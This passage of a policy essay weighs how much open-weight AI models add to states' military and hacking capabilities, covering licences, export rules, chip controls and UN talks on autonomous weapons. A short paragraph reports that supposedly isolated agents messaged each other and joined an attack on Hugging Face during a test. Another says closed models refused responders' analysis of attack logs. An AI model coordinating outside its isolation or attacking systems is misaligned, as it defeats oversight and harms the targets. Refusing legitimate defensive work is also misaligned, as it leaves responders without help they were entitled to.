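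A second ARTEX campaign has a clearer connection to state interests than the first, in which an unidentified attacker used the tool against banks. On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that the espionage group VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses the name PANDA for groups it links to China.

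### Coordination without orders, and what developers can see

Hackers usually give their agents a target, but agents can also coordinate without being told to. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security test, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The models were closed, so the incident isn't evidence of what open models can do.

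Misuse is easier to discover when a model is closed. Anthropic, for example, can examine how customers use Claude, and its September 2026 threat intelligence report describes cases of misuse. Because these cases involve a closed model, they are only indirect evidence about open ones, although someone Anthropic bans could switch to an open model.

Nobody has a comparable view of how models are used on private computers. Researchers learned which models the bank attacker used because the attacker left the files exposed, which a careful intelligence service would try to avoid. The public record probably omits many uses of open models by states, especially on closed military networks.

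## How much open weights add to what states could do anyway

Open weights probably add most to states that can build drones and run large computers but can't soon train a strong model. They add little to the United States and China, which already have strong models, and perhaps less than expected to small states that lack the other parts of a military system. These estimates depend on assumptions about what each state would have done without open weights.

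### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating how much an open model adds to an existing danger. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models raise the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

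Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had made anything worse. In their own analysis, the researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, but low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use AI too.

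The second judgement is out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully used an open model to find software flaws. Two years later, an attacker was targeting South Korean banks with a hacking tool that ran on an open model. An estimate of marginal risk therefore applies only to the models and defences that existed when it was made.

None of the seven studies covered conventional weapons. The table applies the steps to a state that wants drones that can replan when an enemy jams their links.

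| Step | What an analyst would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which state, with what resources, and for what kind of mission |
| Existing risk | What the state can do with narrow software, such as the object detector that the V2U reportedly uses |
| Existing defences | How far the opponent relies on jamming, which works poorly against a drone that needs no link |
| Marginal risk | How much sooner or better the state could build the system with open weights than by its best alternative |
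| Ease of defence | Whether the opponent could adapt in time with interceptors, barriers or decoys |
| Uncertainty | How reliable small models are in flight, and what the state is doing in secret |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes six attributes for profiling threat actors: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The paper covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the attributes also apply to armies. Compared with most criminals, a state can wait longer, pay for several approaches at once and order a company to help.

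Those advantages make it much harder to compare open weights with a state's alternatives. If one analyst assumes that a state without open weights would have no model, and another assumes it would steal one, they will disagree about the marginal risk even when they agree about what the open model can do.

### Counting the months gained

A simple measure of what a state gains from an open model is the time saved. If a state would need 30 months to reach some capability alone, and an open model that provides it arrives after 6 months, the state gains 24 months. A state that would have reached the capability alone in 4 months gains nothing.

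The time an open release saves a state should be measured against the state's fastest alternative. It might train its own model, distil a closed one, steal the weights, buy access, or get a model privately from a national company. If a state needs 30 months to train a model but could distil an adequate one in 12, an open release that gets it there in 6 saves it only 6 months.

Theft is the hardest alternative to assess. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that leaks are a greater risk than releases, because a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and one person with access could leak it. If that person put the weights online, the effect would be much like an open release. But a state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, and it has to steal again to get the next version. The possibility of theft therefore reduces what open weights add, but mainly for states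 with capable spies.

The calculation also has to include the drones, data and trained people that a state needs besides the model. If the state prepares these while it waits for the model, the system is ready when the slowest part is. If the other parts take 20 months, a state that would have waited 30 months for a model has its system after 20 with open weights, so it gains 10 months instead of 24. If they take 36 months, the state gains no time.

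The next table applies this to three imaginary states. All the figures are in months, and I chose them only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| State | Model ready without open weights | Model ready with open weights | Rest of the system ready | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Middle power | 30 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Small state | 60 | 6 | 48 | 12 |

The small state has the most to gain from the model itself, but it has to wait for the other parts of the system. If it could buy finished drones and have the remaining parts ready in 12 months, open weights would save it 48 months, far more than they would save the middle power. How much open weights add to a small state may therefore depend on who is willing to sell it hardware.

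The danger added by getting weapons sooner depends on when a state fights. Gaining eighteen months matters a great deal if the state is at war during that time, and much less if it would have had the same weapons by the time it fought.

### Why China may gain little

China's best open models come from its own companies. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the PLA could ask for them privately, so publication probably saves it little time.

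In 2024, Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. Nover reports in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta called one outdated American model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Meta also said that the researchers had broken its terms and that it had taken unspecified action against them.

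Meta was probably right about ChatBIT, a small chatbot with modest test results. But Meta's argument applies only to countries that can spend on that scale. It also covers only one model, but Chinese researchers used Llama in several military projects and could have switched to each new version. Meta had a commercial interest in downplaying the matter, because it benefits when other developers build on its models.

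In July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that he had never supported such a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He thinks that danger is the same whether or not the models are published, so he warns of a model that China could train in secret.

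This is a good reason to expect restrictions on open weights to have little effect on China's army, but a weaker reason to dismiss the importance of open weights in general. Russia already builds on open models, and it can download the models Chinese companies publish but not those China keeps secret. Publication also gives China's rivals information, because British and American institutes could not have tested Kimi K3 if it had been secret.

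There is no public evidence that such a model exists. Amodei also argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring it within a few months of the American frontier but no closer. If he is right, a secret Chinese model might not be much stronger than the best published one. Anthropic would benefit from the limits on chips and distillation that Amodei recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. A ban would also have protected Anthropic from those competitors, so his opposition to one is more credible.

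### Computing power and the size of the state

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest open models, though free to download, take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Some contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes such models and has an interest in this conclusion, but the hardware requirements support it.

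Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for running Kimi K3. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 could not have run it on those alone. Sixteen H100s with the usual 80 GB of memory each hold 1,280 GB, less than the 1,400 GB that Kimi K3's weights take up.

Computing power is also very unevenly distributed among countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI models usually run on. According to other figures in the paper, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, China about 15%, and all other countries together roughly a tenth.

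These figures are a good guide to who can train a frontier model, but running one is easier than they suggest. A defence ministry needs only enough computers to serve its own staff and agents, not millions of customers. A small hospital could not afford sixty-four accelerators, but a country that buys fighter aircraft could. For such a country, export controls may be a bigger obstacle than price.

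Smaller models need far less hardware. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to run on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. Gomes also cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. A small state can therefore expect to run today's best models cheaply eventually, though larger states will have better ones by then.

### Whether language-model drones favour large or small powers

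Cheap drones have helped weaker armies fight stronger ones. Carnegie AI Safety expects language models to reverse this advantage, because the United States and China can supply a drone's model with far better military intelligence. In 2024, the American military's Maven software drew on 179 live feeds from land, sea, air, space and computer networks. A small state could put the same open model on its drones but would have little intelligence to supply it with.

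Choussat expects the opposite for drones meant to kill large numbers of civilians. Choussat thinks the technology for them already exists or very nearly does, and mostly needs to be put together. Great powers would gain little because they already have nuclear weapons. A rogue state could gain a new way to threaten a much stronger enemy, and its supplies would be hard to cut off because drones use ordinary commercial parts.

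The two arguments are about different missions. An army needs satellites, aircraft and analysts to find a command post far behind the front, while a state willing to attack a whole city needs only to know where the city is. An army defending its own territory falls between these cases. It may know the ground better than a distant superpower, and it can buy satellite images or get intelligence from an ally. Ukraine's soldiers have fought a larger army with such help.

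For indiscriminate drones, better open models could help mainly with the remaining engineering. Choussat expects the United States and China to build fully autonomous drones first, partly because their best AI models can help with military research. Open weights could give other states some of that help. Kimi K3 did poorly in Anthropic's drone tests, which suggests that open models did not offer much of this help in mid-2026, but later ones may do better.

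Language models therefore seem likely to give large powers an advantage in precise, long-range attacks. Small states may not need them to attack civilians. Open weights could make the most difference to states that already have drones, some ability to gather intelligence and a reason to be selective about targets. Iran and Turkey, for example, make large numbers of military drones but do not produce leading language models.

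### Whom withholding delays

Counting only the months that open weights save a hostile state ignores their effect on the people defending against it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a developer that withholds its weights delays attackers more than defenders.

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can find substitutes for a model they can't download, while opportunistic adversaries mostly can't. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some with few resources. The developer can offer the model only through a controlled service, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

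If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, about 17 months. The model assumes constant rates, independent searches by the two groups, and substitutes that are either adequate or useless.

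The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives everyone the model, so the capability it adds for a group at that date is

added capability = *q* × e^(−λt),

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to both, with *q* = 1, release adds 0.39 for adversaries after one year and 0.50 for defenders. It adds more for defenders because they were more likely to be still waiting.

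By the same reasoning, withholding weights gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, defenders get more time. For example, with a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

This does not settle whether a developer should publish, because release is irreversible and also helps opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes. Commey accounts for both, along with the benefits to other users, and finds that each of the four policies is best under some assumptions. With Commey's illustrative values, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. But a head start only helps if defenders put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders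 need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

A rival's release gives an adversary another way to get a substitute, and in Commey's model the rates for different routes add up. Suppose an adversary's rate is 0.2 per year without the rival, and the prospect of a rival release adds 1.0. The average wait falls from five years to ten months, so withholding delays the adversary much less. What the first developer's release would add after one year falls from 0.82 to 0.30. Once the adversary has the rival's weights, withholding no longer limits that adversary, and a developer can justify it only by the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents.

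But if the rival publishes its weights, defenders can download them too. Commey acknowledges that the paper's mathematical model excludes events that supply both groups at once. Adding 1.0 to both rates means the first developer's release would add 63% less for each group after one year. A comparable rival release therefore weakens the case for publishing as well as for withholding. The exception is a defender who can't use the rival's model. The US Defense Department, for example, isn't allowed to use DeepSeek, so an American open model could still help it.

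Commey's evidence comes mostly from hacking, where defenders can use an AI model to find a flaw and write the fix. A country facing a swarm also needs sensors, interceptors and crews, so the same model may be much more useful to the attacker. That can outweigh a difference in how long each side would wait for a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps adversaries slightly more because the model is five times as useful to them. No one has measured these values for military drones, so Commey's framework is more useful for identifying what an analyst needs to know than for choosing a policy.

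### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights could reduce control over AI and make it less safe. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and downloading one is among their few ways to get AI they control. If access closes, demand remains, and users turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, and providers outside Western rules. Regulators then see less of what people are doing, and poorer countries depend more on richer ones.

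The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not whether the restrictions still reduced the overall flow of chips or use of the tools. Neither case involved a restriction on publishing weights.

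The argument that restricting open weights would reduce visibility is weak for armies, because outsiders already can't see how armies use the weights they download. If an army had to use a foreign closed service instead, at least one company could see some of what it was doing. The argument about substitutes is stronger, because a state that can't download an American model can download a Chinese one, so a restriction in one country may achieve little. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to contain in the 1990s, and contrasts both with physical goods that inspectors can trace.

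Gomes also objects that safeguards can be removed from closed models too, because researchers have done it to one through its developer's own fine-tuning service. That is true, but the developer can close the service or the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open models. It adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove them. Its concern is highly motivated malicious actors, and a hostile army would be one.

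Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce risk in some cases, especially for extreme capabilities, and proposes building safeguards into AI chips as an alternative. Gomes also concedes that a country can't have the independence that open weights offer without the ability to remove their safeguards. For military use, that independence and that ability are the same, because an army is independent of a developer when the developer can't block how it uses the model.

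### Whether the benefits offset the military risk

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes this case in an open letter, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

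The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that modified copies are hard to trace. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where an attack might take little time to prepare and a defence could take years.

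The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Commey recounts that the company's response team tried to use commercial closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence inside the company. A closed provider could prevent such refusals by giving verified responders special access, but the team needed help immediately and the open model was available.

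Smaller democracies could gain time just as hostile states do. A country that fears a larger neighbour can run a model that no foreign company or government can withdraw. CSIS made a similar case for the US military in 2024, comparing model weights to the technical data that mechanics need to maintain an aircraft. In one helicopter programme, the US Army had turned down a bid $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open access to the design. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked for studies of the actual savings.

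In a war, open weights give more to the side with fewer alternatives. A middle-sized democracy threatened by a leading AI power gains more than the attacker, which already has strong models. But Russia may gain more if it is fighting a country that can use Western closed models.

Independent researchers benefit more clearly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research on how models work and fail requires the weights, and that scientists can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. A study of how coordination breaks down in teams of up to 100 agents used open models. But much of this research doesn't need the newest model, so delaying a release by several months would probably harm researchers less than it would harm a company under attack.

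Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh these benefits against the risks, and no one has a common unit for measuring both. For the largest open models, the benefits probably outweigh the added military risk at present. Leading powers gain little from these models, most other states still lack important parts of the weapons, and defenders already use the models against hackers. The balance looks worse for a future small model that could reliably direct a drone after jamming. Such a model would save a middle power more time, and that country's neighbours could not protect themselves just by downloading it too.

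## Which controls still work once weights are public

A developer loses most of its control over a model once the weights are public. Choices it made earlier, such as what to leave out of the training data, still have some effect. Limits on chips and weapons, which never depended on the developer, also still have some effect. None of these controls reliably stops a state from using an open model for war. The table lists them in the order they could take effect.

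| Control | Does it survive publication? | Does it bind a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Yes, until someone trains the model on what the developer left out | Weakly, because an army has its own data |
| Testing before release | No, because the developer can't act on later findings | No |
| Staged or withheld release | No | It delays states that have no good alternative |
| Licence terms | On paper | Hardly at all if the state is foreign |
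| Monitoring of use | Only where a company hosts the model for others | Not on the state's own computers |
| Export law on weights | No, under current US rules | Only before publication |
| Limits on chips and components | Yes | Partly, because states can smuggle or substitute |
| Rules on weapons | Yes | Only if the state accepts and obeys them |

### Training data and tests

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects every copy of a model, because the model can't repeat what it never learned. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) calls it unsurprising that models can help with hacking when their training data include texts on the subject.

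Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data works best when the knowledge is specialised and few customers need it, such as details of dangerous pathogens. Drone software mostly requires general programming and mathematics, and replanning requires general reasoning. A developer who left those out would have little to sell. An army can also train the model on what the developer omitted, and it probably has better military data than the developer had.

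Testing a model before release gives the developer a last chance to withhold it. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into an open model, so a useful test has to measure what the model can do without them.

The US government's main testing programme, a voluntary White House framework, covers only closed models, Tech Brew reported in August 2026. It suggested that this was because a safety review would mean little if anyone could remove the safeguards afterwards, and because the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's. The first is a poor reason to skip the review. Early testing matters more for open models because a company can't withdraw them, as it could a closed model, if testers find a problem late.

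The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose a "systemic risk", including open ones, and it applies to any model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Weaker models with a free and open-source licence can qualify for an exemption, but De Gregorio points out that the meaning of "free and open-source" is unclear. Under a strict definition, developers must also publish their training data, which most open-weight developers don't do. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so although it may influence what developers publish, it doesn't control how an army uses a published model.

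### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios, and worked on the model's safeguards. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws. By then, Z.ai said, its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

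*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.ai's explanation that the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. In the company's tests, GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, so the surprise seems to have been how well it could exploit them.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August and acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use them. When the attacks on South Korean banks came to light a month later, the attacker's files showed that GLM-5.3 was one of the models involved. The delay did not prevent these attacks, but it may have prevented others by giving software makers time to fix flaws.

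Two weeks is not long for such repairs. Suppose a software maker takes 90 days on average to fix a flaw and has the same chance of finishing on any day. The share of flaws fixed within 14 days is then

1 − e^(−14/90) ≈ 14%.

A short delay would do even less against drones. Software makers can send out a fix as soon as it is ready, but a country threatened by better drones has to get equipment and train crews. A two-week wait would barely affect the attacking army, because its procurement takes months or years. Only a much longer delay could matter, and only for states without a good substitute.

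Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's best models. This could affect more states than any American restriction, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Russia and many middle powers would keep the models they had already downloaded but lose access to better ones. China's own army would still have access, and foreign testers would know less about the models it had.

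### Why licences fail against a foreign army

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, which allows users to run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and use it commercially. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. An army that runs the model for its own staff would not need a review.

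Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited military use. To enforce such a ban, a company has to discover the breach, find a court with power over the offender and win an effective remedy. A foreign army can run the model on a closed network where the company can't see it. Meta learned about ChatBIT only because the researchers behind it had published a paper. Courts generally can't try a foreign state for its military activities, and a Chinese court is unlikely to rule against the PLA on behalf of an American company. Even a successful lawsuit would not erase the army's copies.

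Licences have more effect on companies than on hostile armies. A defence contractor or cloud provider with customers and property in several countries has reason to avoid a lawsuit. A ban on military use may therefore restrain contractors in countries with strong courts without restraining hostile armies. Meta reduced this imbalance in November 2024 by allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

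### Closed networks and usage policies

De Gregorio lists the safeguards that stop working when users run a model themselves, including limits on the number of requests, access checks, monitoring, and watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a model's output. These safeguards depend on software that the developer operates or that the user can change. A company that hosts an open model can still monitor its customers and cut them off, as Hugging Face could have done with the LAMEHUG malware, but a government with enough computers can run the model without a host.

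Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, describes open weights as a tool of state control and calls them the "most governable architecture", because no supplier can withdraw them. But a state can govern only the copies it holds.

Usage policies do not fully control closed models either. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for a UN research institute, notes that US forces used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, although Anthropic's policy forbids violent uses. No one has confirmed what Claude did, so it is unclear whether this use broke the policy. But the Pentagon still had to ask Anthropic to loosen its limits, which it would not have needed to do with an open model.

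Foreign users can also get around a closed model's controls. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could resemble those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Monitoring still makes access more expensive and less dependable. This may matter more to an army than to a company collecting training data, because an army can't rely on a service that may disappear during a battle.

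### How US export law treats published weights

The United States restricts exports of many goods, software and technical documents that have military uses. But under § 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, unclassified software generally falls outside these restrictions once its owner has made it available to the public without limits on passing it on. Publishing a model can therefore free it from export rules that applied while it was private.

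The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2025, introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It kept the exemption for open weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

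The Commerce Department's rule would have stopped protecting a closed American model's weights once an open model overtook it, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But this meant that any company in the world, including a Chinese one, could weaken the American control by publishing a strong model. The rule was never really tested, because the department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw it.

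Congress or the administration could end the exemption for future open models. Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. Such a law would bind American developers but not Moonshot or Z.ai, and it would not bring back copies already abroad. Anthropic and Nvidia oppose a blanket ban and want regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

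De Gregorio also prefers narrower controls. One proposal is to publish most of a model but keep the components most useful for hacking behind identity checks, though De Gregorio admits this would be technically difficult. It would be even harder for military drones, because the abilities that help a model write drone software also help it write ordinary programs, so there may be no separate component to withhold.

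### Chips for training and chips on drones

Physical goods are easier to control than files. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that regulators came to rely on controlling computing power because training a leading model took large, expensive data centres that few companies could build or hide. Open weights weaken this approach because a state that downloads a model needs none of the computers that trained it.

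*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two ways China's AI improves. In the digital loop, many developers adopt open models and build on them. In the physical loop, factories and robots that use AI produce data for improving it. Luong argues that American chip controls mainly affect the training of leading models, which is part of the digital loop. Open models reduce the computing power that factories need to use AI well, so the physical loop depends less and less on advanced chips.

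Luong focuses mainly on industry, but the same pattern could apply to drones. An army could use an open model in its drones, record what happens and use the recordings to improve the model, without training a large one from scratch.

Limits on training chips may still be useful, although the argument shows that they are insufficient. By Luong's figures, training the American model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If limits on chips slow China's next large model, they also slow the next Chinese model that other states can download.

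Rules based on the amount of computing power used in training also lose their force over time. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability halves every 8.4 months. If training a model today takes ten times as much as a legal threshold, a developer could train an equally capable one below the threshold after

8.4 × log₂(10) ≈ 28 months.

The estimate ranges from 5.3 to 13 months per halving, which means a wait of 18 to 43 months. A threshold can therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones that are just as capable.

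Chinese companies have found many ways around chip controls, including smuggling, front companies and foreign data centres. Just Security reports that some have physically carried training data to computers in Southeast Asia. A senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. The United States also relaxed its policy in January, when it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of normally refusing them.

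Z.ai's record shows the limits of punishing one company. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it still released a strong model, GLM-5.3, nineteen months later. Just Security recommends that the government also list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but acknowledges that some listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

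Chips on drones are even harder to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of powerful processors, but a drone needs only one small commercial computer, and Russia already gets these despite export controls. A state can probably smuggle in a hundred for experiments, but to get a hundred thousand a year it needs a dependable supply and will probably pay more for each. Limits on components are therefore more likely to reduce how many autonomous drones a state builds than to stop it from building any.

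### The talks on autonomous weapons

Rules on weapons apply whether the software is open, closed or written by the army itself. The main talks on these rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covers systems that combine weapons with other technology. It does not mention general-purpose models or model weights, so it would not bar a state from downloading a model, fine-tuning it or using it to write drone software. The rules would apply to a model only if it were part of an autonomous weapon.

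Some of its provisions would still matter for such weapons. States should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An army that replaced the model on its drones with a stronger open one would probably need a new review. Moonshot released two major models between July and November 2026, so an army that wanted every upgrade would either face frequent reviews or be strongly tempted to skip them. States should also limit what types of target a weapon can attack on its own, and where, for how long and how many times it can do so.

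A later draft, from July 2026, required such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That standard would be hard to meet for a drone directed by a language model, because the model may respond differently to small changes in its input and its explanations of its actions aren't always accurate.

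The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but objected to two omissions. The text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not after it returns to its normal route. A weapon that has identified the bus as a target might not detect the change. The ICRC also warned that weapons designed to attack people could spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces.

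The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting later that month, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control.

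At the review conference in November, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were no longer in the text.

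The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The experts' new two-year mandate leaves open whether the text will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward", but Løvold, who favours binding rules, thinks their supporters will have to pursue them elsewhere.

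Groups of willing states negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage companies and smaller states from making them, but it would not bind the powers that stayed out. Voluntary declarations have the same weakness. Grantland and colleagues report that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit signed a declaration on military AI, but that the United States and China did not.

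Even states that joined a treaty would find it hard to check whether the others were complying. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and an army could turn one into the other by changing its software. Inspectors could count drones as they count missiles, but the count wouldn't show what the drones would do after launch. Wreckage and mission records might reveal a violation, though usually only after an attack.

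### Controls on models, controls on use and defences

Controls on models act earliest and can affect every later user, but they work only if every leading developer cooperates, because a single company can undo the others' restraint by publishing a comparable model. These controls also don't affect weapons that work without a language model, such as Russia's V2U.

Rules on how a weapon may be used apply whatever model it runs. A commander who must limit an attack to a small area and to military vehicles has to do so whether the drone runs an old object detector or the newest open model. But such rules depend on states' consent and honesty, so they are more likely to restrain an army that already takes legal advice than a government that deliberately attacks civilians.

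Defences against drones need no cooperation from the attacker or the developer. Jamming has been one of the cheapest, but it is much less useful against a drone that can continue without a radio link or satellite navigation. Defenders then have to rely more on guns, interceptor drones, nets, decoys and camouflage. Camouflage and decoys worked against every model in Anthropic's simulations, so these cheap defences may remain useful for some time.

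Better models could still make these defences less effective. Suppose 100 drones have to pass two layers of defence, each of which stops 80% of the drones that reach it. The number that get through is

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.

If the drones adapt well enough to cut each layer's success rate to 60%, 16 get through instead of 4, so a moderate loss of effectiveness at each layer quadruples the number that reach their targets. The defender can add a third layer but must pay for more interceptors and crews, while Russia's simplest Molniya drones cost only about $300 each.

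Defences also protect only the places where they are installed. A wealthy country can guard its air bases and power stations but not every street, and a poor country may not be able to guard even its bases and power stations. Defences of this kind do not protect people whose own government uses an open model to search their messages and photographs. They depend on domestic courts and laws, which are often weakest in the countries where the danger is greatest.
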